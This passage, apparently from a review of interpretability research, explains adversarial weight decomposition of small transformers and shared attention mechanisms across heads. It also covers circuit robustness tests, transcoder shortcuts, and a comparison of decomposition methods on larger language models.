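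$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \qquad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1,$$

and trains the subcomponents so that the model's output stays close to the original. A subcomponent with $g_c = 0$ may therefore be fully present, partly present or absent. Some of the multipliers $m_c$ are random. An adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Another part of the training objective pushes the values of $g_c$ down, so that only a few subcomponents count as important at each token.

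The adversary matters when subcomponents cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent writes +3 and another writes −3 along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test could classify both as unimportant. An adversary can remove only one, which changes the result by 3, so both must count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents across the 24 matrices, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When only these were kept, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the description leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

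### One behaviour across several heads

A subcomponent of W_Q or W_K can extend over all the heads in a layer. For head $h$ and distance $\Delta$ (no longer the remainder), its QK matrix becomes

$$(W_Q^h)^T R_\Delta^T W_K^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\left[(u_{Q,c}^h)^T R_\Delta^T\, u_{K,c'}^h\right] v_{K,c'}^T,$$

again apart from the small remainders. The number in brackets shows how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact in that head at that distance.

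L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head in this model, but it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in layer 1 also attend there. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent explain most of this previous-token attention. They are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, and interact most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended there. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. This is good causal evidence that several heads share one mechanism for choosing where to attend. The heads may still move different information, since their OV circuits seemed to read mostly separate subspaces.

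The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. This pair makes heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text, at distances that vary between heads. L1H1 therefore takes part in at least two behaviours, both of which also involve other heads.

### Small circuits that fail a harder test

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that could support this prediction. When they searched without an adversary, they found six. Four carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model.

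But when an adversary chose how much of each remaining subcomponent to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the answer, but they couldn't suppress competing predictions from the rest of the model. When the search included the adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that this problem affects much of the research on finding circuits. The criticism is stronger against studies that claim the parts outside their circuit don't matter than against those that only claim to have found a route that contributes to the answer. The adversarial test also has no natural stopping point. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their own decomposition, 20 steps of adversarial search gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, while 320 steps gave 40. They acknowledge that demanding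 complete robustness could mean rejecting a good explanation, because an adversary can combine tiny effects that would never occur together in normal use.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent in layer 2 responded to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its writing direction so that it promoted "o", which turned emoticons into surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained correction to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples changed emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. When trained on only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The edit is only a first demonstration, because they had picked a task with unusually suitable subcomponents.

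### Transcoders or weight components

Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP layers it imitates, so it can learn a different mechanism. Training a cross-layer transcoder can even reward this. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 detects "Copenhagen", and a neuron in layer 5 reads its output and writes "Denmark". A single transcoder feature in layer 1 can write both neurons' outputs. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But if something blocks the signal before layer 5, the transcoder still writes "Denmark" when the real model no longer does.

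Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk. For the text "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer transcoder hid. They still preferred the cross-layer version because its graphs are simpler. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. In another, 61% of the influence could be traced back to the input tokens rather than to errors, compared with 37%. An analyst can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from real simplicity and how much from shortcuts.

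Transcoders also tend to split general features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. In the four-layer model, the number of features in use kept growing with the size of the transcoder, but the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available rose eightfold. The subcomponents also gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objectives.

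It is less clear that their method works in larger models. Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix from each of three models, alongside transcoders and their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
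|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD learns features of the residual stream together with the weight components and uses each feature to switch one component on or off. It also trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output directly, which gives a clearer signal in a deep model than matching the final output does. In the GPT-2 small induction head L5H5, ASPD found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The key component was broader than expected, responding to tokens after any name, not just the repeated one.

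ASPD doesn't require its components to survive adversarial removal, because Cao and colleagues found that adding the earlier method's tests had mixed or harmful effects. Their comparison therefore shows which components are easier to recognise from examples, but a component can be easy to recognise without matching the model's real mechanism. No method in this comparison has yet done well at producing components that meet both criteria in a large model.

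Cao and colleagues also mention models whose weights are interpretable by design, including the weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI researchers described in 2025. Training keeps most of these transformers' weights at zero, so each part has few connections, which an analyst can follow without first learning a replacement. As with bilinear MLP layers, developers have to train such a model specially, and a circuit found in it doesn't show how an existing dense model does the same task.
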